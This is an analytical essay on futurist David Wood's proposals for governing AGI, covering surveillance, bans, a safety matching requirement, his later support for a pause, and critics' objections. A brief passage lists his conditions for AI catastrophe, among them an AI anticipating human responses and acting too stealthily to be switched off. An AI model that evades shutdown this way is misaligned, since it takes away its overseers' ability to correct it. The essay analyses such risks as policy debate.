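The chapter on surveillance, Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, starts with Wood's fear that advancing technology will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of a few embittered people. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 article "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which Bostrom imagines that anyone could have released atomic energy by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Wood proposes four responses: offering people a future good enough that fewer of them want to destroy it, keeping track of possible weapons, developing countermeasures, and watching for signs of a planned attack.

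Wood extends this monitoring to developers who risk a disaster without intending one, and compares them to drunk drivers. Because drunk drivers endanger other people, society lets the police stop them and test their breath, even if the record reveals where they were that night. Wood argues that organisations that put others at serious risk similarly lose the right to complain about records of what they do.

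But in this example the police stop a driver because of erratic driving, while pervasive surveillance also covers careful people before anyone suspects them. The law also sets a numerical limit for blood alcohol, so drivers know what it forbids, whereas Wood's principles set no such limits.

Wood argues that people can tolerate intrusive access, citing doctors, lawyers and company IT staff, who see confidential information and can face penalties for misusing it. He also mentions cockpit voice recorders, whose recordings investigators use only after an accident. But he concedes that while patients agree to let doctors see their records, a would-be bomber will not consent to surveillance under his system and will try to evade it. The watchers would therefore have to keep some methods secret, and Wood expects people who distrust officials to wonder what else they are hiding.

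Wood's safeguard is a separation of powers. One part of the state does the monitoring, another oversees it, and elected representatives supervise both. Journalists, researchers and courts can challenge the whole process. His model is MI5, Britain's domestic security service, whose agents answer to internal supervisors, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and a parliamentary committee. These overseers all belong to a single state, but a worldwide system would need overseers that rival governments trusted, and Wood doesn't describe any.

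### Objections to surveillance

Several scholars have criticised Bostrom's article in terms that also apply to Wood. Bostrom's proposals go further than Wood's and, according to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), could involve making every citizen wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Wood suggests nothing like that, but he never says what "pervasive" would cover.

Cremer and Kemp argue that governments use emergencies to take powers that they then keep, and that greater fear makes this easier. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Edward Snowden exposed the PRISM surveillance programme only in 2013. This is a problem for Wood because another of his success factors, "persistent urgency", includes keeping the public afraid of catastrophe. He also wants people to feel wonder at the possible benefits, but that would not stop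 officials from exploiting the fear. His layers of oversight are a serious but incomplete answer to abuse, since American surveillance already had a special court and congressional committees overseeing it before Snowden's disclosures.

Cremer and Kemp also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Oversight doesn't resolve this problem, since a lawful system can still miss threats. The objection is weaker for large AI laboratories, which are harder to hide than a terrorist cell. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as powerful states and huge technology companies, often control the surveillance too. If a government were secretly building AGI, its own security service would be unlikely to report it.

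In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so increases the danger the surveillance was meant to reduce. The main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Ćirković would supplement Bostrom's measures by mapping dangerous technologies in advance and reducing the number of people whom oppression drives to extremes. Wood's plan already includes something similar to both, because he wants to track possible weapons and give people hope.

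It is also unclear whose interests the system would serve. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that protecting "humanity" could become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. A scheme in which seven rich countries write the rules and then sanction everyone else raises that concern. Wood wants people in every country to help improve the principles and share the benefits, but most of the rules would already be set by the time a latecomer joined.

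*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that, in the worst case, intense surveillance combined with restricting AI to a trusted minority could produce an entrenched totalitarian regime. Such a regime would be the kind of irreversible failure Wood wants to prevent, so a monitoring system should have to pass the same tests as any other dangerous technology.

For AGI, it may be enough to monitor chips rather than people, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this approach but admits that the technology for checking compliance is immature. Chip monitoring also carries privacy risks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that leaked information could spread one developer's breakthroughs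 to its competitors and so speed up AI development. Still, chip monitoring would intrude on far fewer people. Wood's plan is broader partly because he wants one system for every dangerous technology, including weapons that need no special hardware.

### Whether to ban AGI

Since the principles might fail, Wood asks whether the world should prevent AGI altogether. He divides the question into whether a ban is feasible, whether it is desirable, and whether anyone can tell where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins.

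A ban on AGI and Wood's principles would both have to apply worldwide, and the same coalition and sanctions could enforce either. Wood thinks countries would accept the principles more easily because they rule out dangerous shortcuts rather than AGI itself. He still considers a global ban credible if someone could make a case strong enough to persuade governments with very different ideologies.

Wood lists three reasons for wanting to build AGI: curiosity, a better understanding of the human mind, and help with problems that people can't solve. He quotes Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose examples of such problems include cancer, climate change and energy. Wood says that giving up these hopes would be unpopular unless narrower AI and other technologies could fulfil them, and nobody yet knew whether they could. He doesn't weigh the benefits against the chance of catastrophe,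 although his argument requires it. A society can't recover from extinction as it can from a delay in curing cancer, terrible as that delay would be for the people who died waiting.

Wood worries most about the dividing line. In 2021, four DeepMind researchers proposed that trial-and-error learning aimed at maximising a reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. Wood calls this a minority view but thinks it rash to rule out. If it is right, enlarging existing systems, or improving them in almost any other way, could lead to AGI. He considers it "extremely unlikely" that the world could halt all such projects. Experts have also misjudged how close a breakthrough was. Transpolitica's chapter on measuring AGI describes a 2014 survey in which AI researchers guessed that a computer would need about ten years to beat the best players of the board game Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did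 so in less than two.

This is a good objection to a ban that tries to stop just short of AGI, but it is weaker against a more cautious one. Like a speed limit, a ban could leave a margin for safety. It could forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power, so nobody would need to know where AGI begins. This would block some harmless research, and regulators would have to lower the limit as methods improved.

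### The matching requirement

Wood later came to favour a pause, but in 2022 he settled on a matching requirement. Governments would require work on making AI safe and beneficial to receive as much effort and as many resources as work on making it more capable. He presents this as a way to speed up safety work dramatically without trying to slow AGI down. The required research would cover alignment and control, public understanding of the risks, and ways to detect that a system is approaching AGI before the transition becomes unstoppable.

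Suppose a laboratory spends 9 units on capability and 1 on safety. It could comply by raising safety spending to 9, which would bring its total to 18 without slowing capability work. Or it could keep its total at 10 and spend 5 on each, which would cut capability spending by 44%. Wood evidently has the first option in mind, but a laboratory that can't raise more money would have to choose something closer to the second. The rule might therefore slow a poorer company sharply while barely affecting a rich one's progress.

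Wood doesn't say how to measure effort. If half of a laboratory's researchers work on safety but the other half use nearly all its chips, it complies when effort is measured by headcount but not when it is measured by computing power. Wood also doesn't say how to classify work that serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but it also makes it a better product. If a laboratory spent 9 units of effort on capabilities and 1 on safety, and 4 of the 9 went to work like this, it could relabel those 4 as safety and report an even split without changing what it does.

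Equal spending wouldn't guarantee equal progress, either. A laboratory could spend 9 units on alignment and fail to solve it, and this rule would still let it continue. The halting principle might then apply, but somebody would have to decide when. The chapter on measuring AGI doesn't help with that decision, because it treats unexpectedly fast progress as a reason for analysts to revise their assumptions, and none of its milestones triggers a halt.

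### Who would order a halt

Wood raises this question himself in Transpolitica's *Growing a coalition of the willing*, where he also quotes Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt. His answer is such a coalition, which would include parliaments, professional groups, voters and international bodies such as the European Union, the G7 and parts of the United Nations. It could build support for a halt. At Toyota, a worker who saw a fault could pull a cord to stop work, but Wood doesn't say which member of the coalition could order a halt, who would hear an appeal, or who would decide that work could resume.

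American laws on advanced AI require much less than Wood does, although some pending bills would let a regulator block a model. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes duties centred on deployment, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of at most $1 million per violation, which is little to a company spending billions. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, as Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, covering the period to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a federal draft that would also override state AI laws. *The strongest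 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR, which would require official approval before release, comes closest to Wood's halting principle, but Wood wants to be able to stop a project during development, when a dangerous system might already be running inside the laboratory. The bills would also evaluate what a model can do, whereas the matching requirement concerns how its developer divides its effort.

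## Reception and Wood's turn to a pause, 2022 to 2026

*The Singularity Principles* brought Wood interviews and endorsements but very little independent scrutiny. The biggest challenge to his 2022 plan came from Wood himself, who by August 2025 thought that pausing work that could lead to AGI mattered more than planning how to govern AGI when it arrived.

### Interviews and endorsements

Many of the people who publicised the book already knew its author. Nikola Danaylov, who runs the Singularity Weblog, had interviewed Wood twice before their two-hour conversation in October 2022. In *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*, Danaylov (2022) called the book a "unique, comprehensive, and principled framework". His favourite line from the interview defined the Singularity as the change brought about by "greater-than-human intelligence". The book's preface attributes the change to AGI instead,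 so the publicity repeated the ambiguity between AGI and superintelligence.

Wood was also a guest on The Feedback Loop, a podcast from Singularity University, whose looser use of "singularity" he had set aside in the book. The episode, *Principles of the Singularity* (2022), came out on 21 November. According to the description on Singularity's website, it covered whether people should merge with AI and what might push the world towards a negative singularity. Neither that description nor Di Berardo's notice for the Millennium Project, a network in which Wood holds a post, assesses the principles. The notice largely repeats the book's blurb.

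The bookseller SureShot Books reprints seven endorsements under the heading "Reviewer comments". They are publicity for the book, which Wood's own firm, Delta Wisdom, published. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy praises the book as an introduction to AI safety, and most of the others praise its overview of the subject. Only Hugh Shields, founder of the Centre for Research into AI and Mankind, comments on the principles themselves, which he calls "a strong basis" for managing what is coming.

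Searches of the web, arXiv and PubMed found no independent review of the book and no academic paper that cites it. arXiv and PubMed hold little futurist writing, so a few citations may exist elsewhere. It is unclear whether any government has used the principles.

### Chace's objection

The most substantial criticism came from Calum Chace, who writes about AI and hosts the London Futurists podcast with Wood. In their episode on the book, Chace said he was partly unconvinced.

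Chace sees three ways superintelligence might turn out well for people: they might be lucky, solve the control or alignment problem mathematically, or merge with the machines by uploading their brains. Wood proposed a fourth, faster progress on morality itself, so that people know what they want AI to do. In *Taking back control of the singularity*, Chace answers that moral philosophers have been arguing since the ancient Greeks and that a good outcome for a utilitarian may be a terrible one for a Buddhist. He doubts that anyone could settle such disputes within a few decades. He said on the podcast that if nobody does, people are relying on luck.

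Wood cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that people with different beliefs can agree on general principles. Chace replied that the declaration is very broad and often ignored. Wood then suggested starting with narrower questions, such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons, perhaps with help from AI.

Chace is probably right that nobody will complete moral philosophy in time, but much of Wood's framework doesn't require that. People who disagree on most moral questions can still support a rule against building a machine that nobody can switch off. His objection is much stronger against alignment, because whoever builds a superintelligence that people can't control has to give it particular values. Merging with machines doesn't avoid the problem. Chace concedes that uploading a brain might require a superintelligence's help, and people would be relying on luck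 for that superintelligence to be helpful.

### Steering rather than stopping, 2023

In early 2023 Wood was still far from supporting a halt. *Nuclear-level catastrophe: four responses* (Wood, 2023) began with a survey of 327 researchers in language technology, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Wood sorted people's reactions to that danger into denial, sabotage, trust and hustle.

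Wood used "sabotage" to describe the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time researcher on AGI risk, who had talked of destroying the world's large collections of AI chips and paying leading researchers to do nothing. Wood was "deeply sceptical" that anyone could stop AI development. As in the book, he thought AGI might emerge from ordinary improvements, even to fact-checking software. Many researchers also hoped to cure cancer or solve nuclear fusion, and money wouldn't persuade them to give up. Wood preferred to "hustle", meaning urgent research into safety and forms of global monitoring that wouldn't require an autocratic world government.

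Three days later, Wood told fellow campaigners to drop some of their favourite examples, including the story of an AI that eliminates cancer by killing everyone, a version of which he had used in the book. He said the public found such stories unconvincing and would respond better to dangers they already worried about, such as autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens.

In March he reduced his argument to five minimum conditions for a catastrophe. A software system would have to influence the real world, have access to something that could seriously harm people, behave in ways they might not anticipate, foresee and counter their responses, and act too quickly or stealthily to be switched off in time. He pointed out that none of this requires a fast take-off. This improved on the 2022 case for urgency, since critics such as Thorstad had good reasons to doubt rapid self-improvement.

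OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with risks from technology, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause work on larger models. Wood and Chace debated the letter on their podcast, London Futurists. The notes for the episode, *GPT*, mention both a version of control "with the help of a temporary pause" and the danger that a long ban would give bad actors time to build AGI first. The notes generally don't record which host held which view.

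Wood made his own position clearer in June, when he replied to an article by the philosopher Max More. He rejected the choice between stopping advanced AI and rushing towards it, and recommended "responsible development" as a third way. He wrote that people worried about catastrophe were "emphatically" not saying that everyone was doomed unless all development stopped.

The two also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. More had quoted a list of eight conditions that must all hold before AI threatens humanity's existence. If each had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all eight would be about 0.4%. Wood objected that AI can fail in several separate ways, so the probabilities should be added rather than multiplied. With four independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 34%. (Simple addition gives 40%, because it counts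 cases with two or more failures more than once.)

The calculation needs both steps, because Wood's five conditions from March must all hold whichever way the system fails. If there were a 50% chance that all five held, and each of the four failures then had a 10% chance, the total risk would be about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show that Wood was right to reject More's method and wrong that multiplication has no place.

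### From governing AGI to pausing it

Wood changed his mind about a pause between June 2023 and August 2025. During part of that period he worked on the Millennium Project's study of how to govern AGI. He helped write the 22 questions for its expert interviews and conducted several of the interviews. In July 2025 he listed the campaign groups Pause AI and Control AI, and his own book, among the serious efforts to deal with AI risk.

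Wood announced the change on dw2 on 25 August 2025, in a review of the book that came out of the study. He wrote that his views had "evolved" but named no event that changed them. His priority was now to pause the development and deployment of any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the world had good reason to be highly confident that any AGI built afterwards would be beneficial. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, Wood's has no end date and could last for decades if nobody solves the safety problem.

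Wood's main reason for supporting a pause was that the world doesn't need AGI to reach sustainable superabundance. He believed that wise use of AI "only modestly more capable" than the systems of 2025 would be enough. Building AGI might produce the same abundance as a side effect, but at far greater risk. The 2022 book had left open whether other technologies could deliver AGI's benefits, and Wood didn't prove in 2025 that they could. But AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so if he was right, the world may already have most of the AI it needs.

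Wood also drew a diagram of possible futures up to 2045. He gave the world about a two-thirds chance of pausing its rush to AGI, and a one-in-twelve chance of still being in roughly its present state in 2045. He called these ballpark estimates. He thought catastrophe was possible with or without a pause, but much more likely without one.

One commenter put the chance of a pause at 0.01, far below Wood's estimate. Others said that a pause was impossible or that some AI organisations were ungovernable. The gap between the two estimates matters less to Wood's recommendation than it seems to. If, to use invented figures, the chance of catastrophe were 20% with a pause and 60% without one, the overall risk would be 33% on Wood's estimate and almost 60% on the commenter's. In both cases, raising the chance of a pause by ten percentage points would cut the overall risk by four points. Whether campaigning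 is worthwhile therefore depends on how far it can shift the odds, and a person who thinks a pause truly impossible believes that it can't shift them at all.

### How a pause might come about

Wood replied that "no organisation is ungovernable" if there is enough public or political will, and noted that powerful companies in China and the United States had complied with government controls. Small laboratories would be harder to police, but he thought they were unlikely to have enough computing power to reach a breakthrough first.

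This is a fair answer about companies, but it leaves open where the political will would come from, and it is no help if the government itself wants AGI for military or economic reasons. The point about small laboratories also gets weaker over time, because better training methods let developers achieve more with the same chips.

Wood set out five steps towards a pause:

1. Make it undeniable that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe within decades or even years.
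2. Identify the bottlenecks where governments can apply controls, such as large clusters of AI chips and the few companies with a unique role in making the most advanced ones.
3. Set up independent monitors and auditors, along with tamperproof ways to shut systems down remotely.
4. Show that these controls would secure the benefits people want from superintelligence more reliably than a race would.
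5. Begin with simple agreements between a few countries and strengthen them as public support grows.

The steps on bottlenecks and verification are more practical than the "pervasive surveillance" of 2022, because they focus on equipment that only a few companies can make or afford. Making the danger undeniable is much harder, because the clearest proof that a superintelligence is dangerous would be the disaster itself. Governments would have to act before then, based on tests, smaller incidents and argument.

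Wood cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. He argues that, in the 1980s, the prospect of a nuclear winter helped change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders, who had seemed locked into building ever more dangerous weapons. This example is a useful reply to the claim that rivals never restrain themselves. Scientists published their main warnings about nuclear winter in 1983, and the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

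But limiting AI differs from limiting missiles in important ways. Inspectors could count missiles, whereas a dangerous computer program can be copied in secret. Neither side expected extra warheads to cure diseases or make its companies rich. The two governments also owned the weapons they gave up, while private companies in several countries are building advanced AI.

Wood compared a pause with continued development under oversight in a table of strengths and weaknesses. He warned that governance might be too slow to keep up with AI, and that a pause might lead to stagnation or "black market" AGI. His historical examples of a pause include nuclear test bans, moratoria on research into human cloning, and the winding down of the Apollo space programme. Apollo is a poor example because the United States stopped going to the Moon after winning the race and nobody had to enforce the decision.

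The two options also overlap more than they appear to in the table. A pause needs the same monitoring, treaties and penalties that Wood wanted for governing AGI, but the default changed after 2022. The matching requirement would have let a laboratory carry on towards AGI as long as it put equal effort into safety, whereas a pause would require it to stop until there was good reason to believe that the result would be safe.

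### Where to draw the line

A reader, Bill Trowbridge, asked Wood how to tell better AI from AGI. Trowbridge said the line is hard to draw, so developers will probably keep improving AI until it becomes AGI. Wood answered that people don't give up whenever they meet a hard problem, and recommended *A Narrow Path*, a set of proposals by Control AI, as a starting point.

That was a weak reply to an objection Wood had raised himself. In 2022 the objection was one of his main reasons for doubting that a ban could work, and in February 2023 he still thought ordinary improvements might tip a system into AGI. He didn't explain in August 2025 why this no longer ruled out a halt, and in November he again called the dividing line "a tough challenge".

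Wood has better answers available. A cautious limit on computing power could work for a pause as well as for a ban. His wording also suggests a more specific test. Because he is concerned with AI that could improve itself, regulators could restrict the use of AI to design more powerful AI. That boundary is blurred too, since developers already rely on AI to write code and run experiments, but inspectors could at least look for this activity.

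### Making a pause easier to accept

By November 2025, Wood thought that the call for a pause would fail on its own. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) argued that anyone who hopes AI will cure ageing will resist a pause unless there is another way to get the cure. He wanted developers to prioritise safer kinds of advanced AI that lack autonomy and a will of their own, and whose reasoning people can follow. His examples included "Scientist AI", a term favoured by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Anthony Aguirre's "Tool AI".

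Wood compared safer AI to clean energy. People who wouldn't give up fossil fuels for the climate will switch willingly once clean energy is cheaper. Similarly, developers might move to safer AI without anyone pleading with them to pause. Wood admitted that this was too simple, because powerful interests defend the existing system in both cases.

Customers may also be paying for the feature that makes AI dangerous, its autonomy. A solar panel and a coal plant supply the same electricity, but an AI that can work alone for a week is more useful to many businesses than one that needs approval for each step. Safer AI might therefore succeed in science and medicine, where users value explanations, but lose elsewhere. To complete the switch, governments would have to restrict autonomous systems, which would again require enforcement.

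*Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) applied the same thinking to ageing in February. Wood had often heard people argue that AI might kill everyone but ageing certainly will, so the gamble on AI is worthwhile. In response, he proposed funding experiments that would combine eight treatments in middle-aged mice, aiming to at least double their remaining lifespan. If the experiments succeeded, people would see that defeating ageing needn't wait for superintelligence.

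Wood called this a hypothesis and offered no data on how many AI developers are hurrying for this reason. He is also executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments, and he ended the main argument by asking for donations. He accepted that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the race, and success in the mouse experiments wouldn't change those motives. In the same post he described the work as a complement to alignment, regulation and "selective AI pauses", a more modest phrase than the global pause of August 2025. He didn't say whether he meant to narrow his demand.

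### The owners of AGI

In December 2025, Wood posted a set of notes on dw2 about what he called the "Oligarch Control Problem". He argued that even if AGI obeys its owners, most people could lose their economic power once it does almost every job better than they can. They would then depend on the few people who control the most advanced systems.

Wood thought that even a generous owner might put personal security first and consider striking before the others did, because each would have reason to fear that a rival might gain a brief advantage and use it to attack. He saw the same logic among several superintelligences. He had little faith in moral appeals to either group, and he wanted action while ordinary people still had some leverage.

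The warning adds a political reason for stopping before AGI. Solving the alignment problem could make oligarchs more powerful by giving them machines that reliably obey. A pause would preserve the value of human work for a while, though it could also protect the companies that were ahead when it began. Wood would need to pair the pause with limits on how those companies could use the systems they already had.

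### The design commitments of July 2026

Wood took up concentrated power again in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), which he posted on 25 July. "Technoprogressive" refers to the belief that good outcomes depend on both technology and social institutions. The post contains two premises and 28 commitments, grouped under moral standing, honest use of evidence, and power and risk. He offers them as a checklist for judging institutions and policies as well as technologies. Several have close relatives among the 21 principles:

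| Subject | 2022 principles | July 2026 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tails | Avoid monocultures and look for hidden connections | The same advice, with AI-driven trading as a new concern |
| Accountability | Hold developers responsible for cutting corners | Apply more scrutiny to anyone with more power, including states |
| Disinformation | Penalise harmful falsehoods about technology | Trust dishonest sources less, and protect honest disagreement |
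| Human control | People approve what AI proposes during development | Accountable institutions can correct AI systems and withdraw their authority |
| Evidence of safety | Verify a product before release | For some catastrophic risks, show that the design is safe before testing it |
| Concentrated power | No separate principle | Demand exceptionally strong reasons for any arrangement that would be hard to reverse |

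The commitment on disinformation is milder than its predecessor because Wood now asks people to withdraw their trust and doesn't mention penalties. The commitment on human control is stronger. In 2022 Wood justified oversight by the limits of AI's understanding, but he now says no system should gain irreversible authority over humanity merely because it is more intelligent or efficient. He adds that human control isn't enough if the humans in control are accountable to nobody.

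One of the new commitments, "Anticipate that power will resist accountability," corrects some of the book's optimism. Wood had expected companies to fight regulation, but he relied heavily on consensus and democratic reform to overcome their resistance. He now tells planners to assume that states, armed forces, companies and rich individuals will exploit loopholes and undermine reforms. A related commitment is to rebuild the foundations of good government, such as tax revenue and workers' bargaining power, before AI erodes them. His suggestions include public wealth funds, taxes on scarce computing power, new kinds of union, and protected funding for regulators.

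The strictest change applies to technologies that could escape during a test, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. Wood requires clear evidence of their safety at the design stage. The Hugging Face break-in that same month shows why evidence from a test can come too late.

The commitment could stop the most advanced AI projects until researchers find a different way to build AI, although Wood's July 2025 post on dw2 never calls for a pause. In the post, Wood wrote that developers grow modern AI systems rather than build them, and that the systems' abilities emerge without a detailed specification. A developer who doesn't know what a model will be able to do can hardly prove from its design that it will be safe. Experiments on smaller models would provide some evidence, but a dangerous ability might appear only in the larger one. How many projects the commitment would stop depends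 largely on how Wood would decide which ones carry a plausible risk of catastrophe, and he gives no threshold.

He is more open about such gaps than he was in 2022. He lists pairs of commitments that conflict, such as personal agency and preventing catastrophe, but leaves the conflicts for later discussion. He proposes warning signs that the time for reform is running out, including a long fall in entry-level hiring and a shrinking share of national income going to workers, and says these signs need more precise thresholds. He also admits that the most powerful organisations may ignore the arrangement. The new list has no equivalent of the 2022 principle "Halt development if principles are not upheld", so it is even less clear who could stop a project.

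Wood has not resolved these questions in his later posts of 2026. In September he published ChatGPT's answer to the claim that AI has no "true understanding". He endorsed its conclusion that a system could become extremely capable, and therefore dangerous, without understanding things as people do. In October, *AGI and Social Coherence* (Wood, 2026) publicised a Millennium Project survey about how AGI could strengthen society by 2035. The survey is about managing AGI's effects rather than preventing its arrival, but the Millennium Project chose the question, so his publicising it doesn't show that Wood has given up on a pause.
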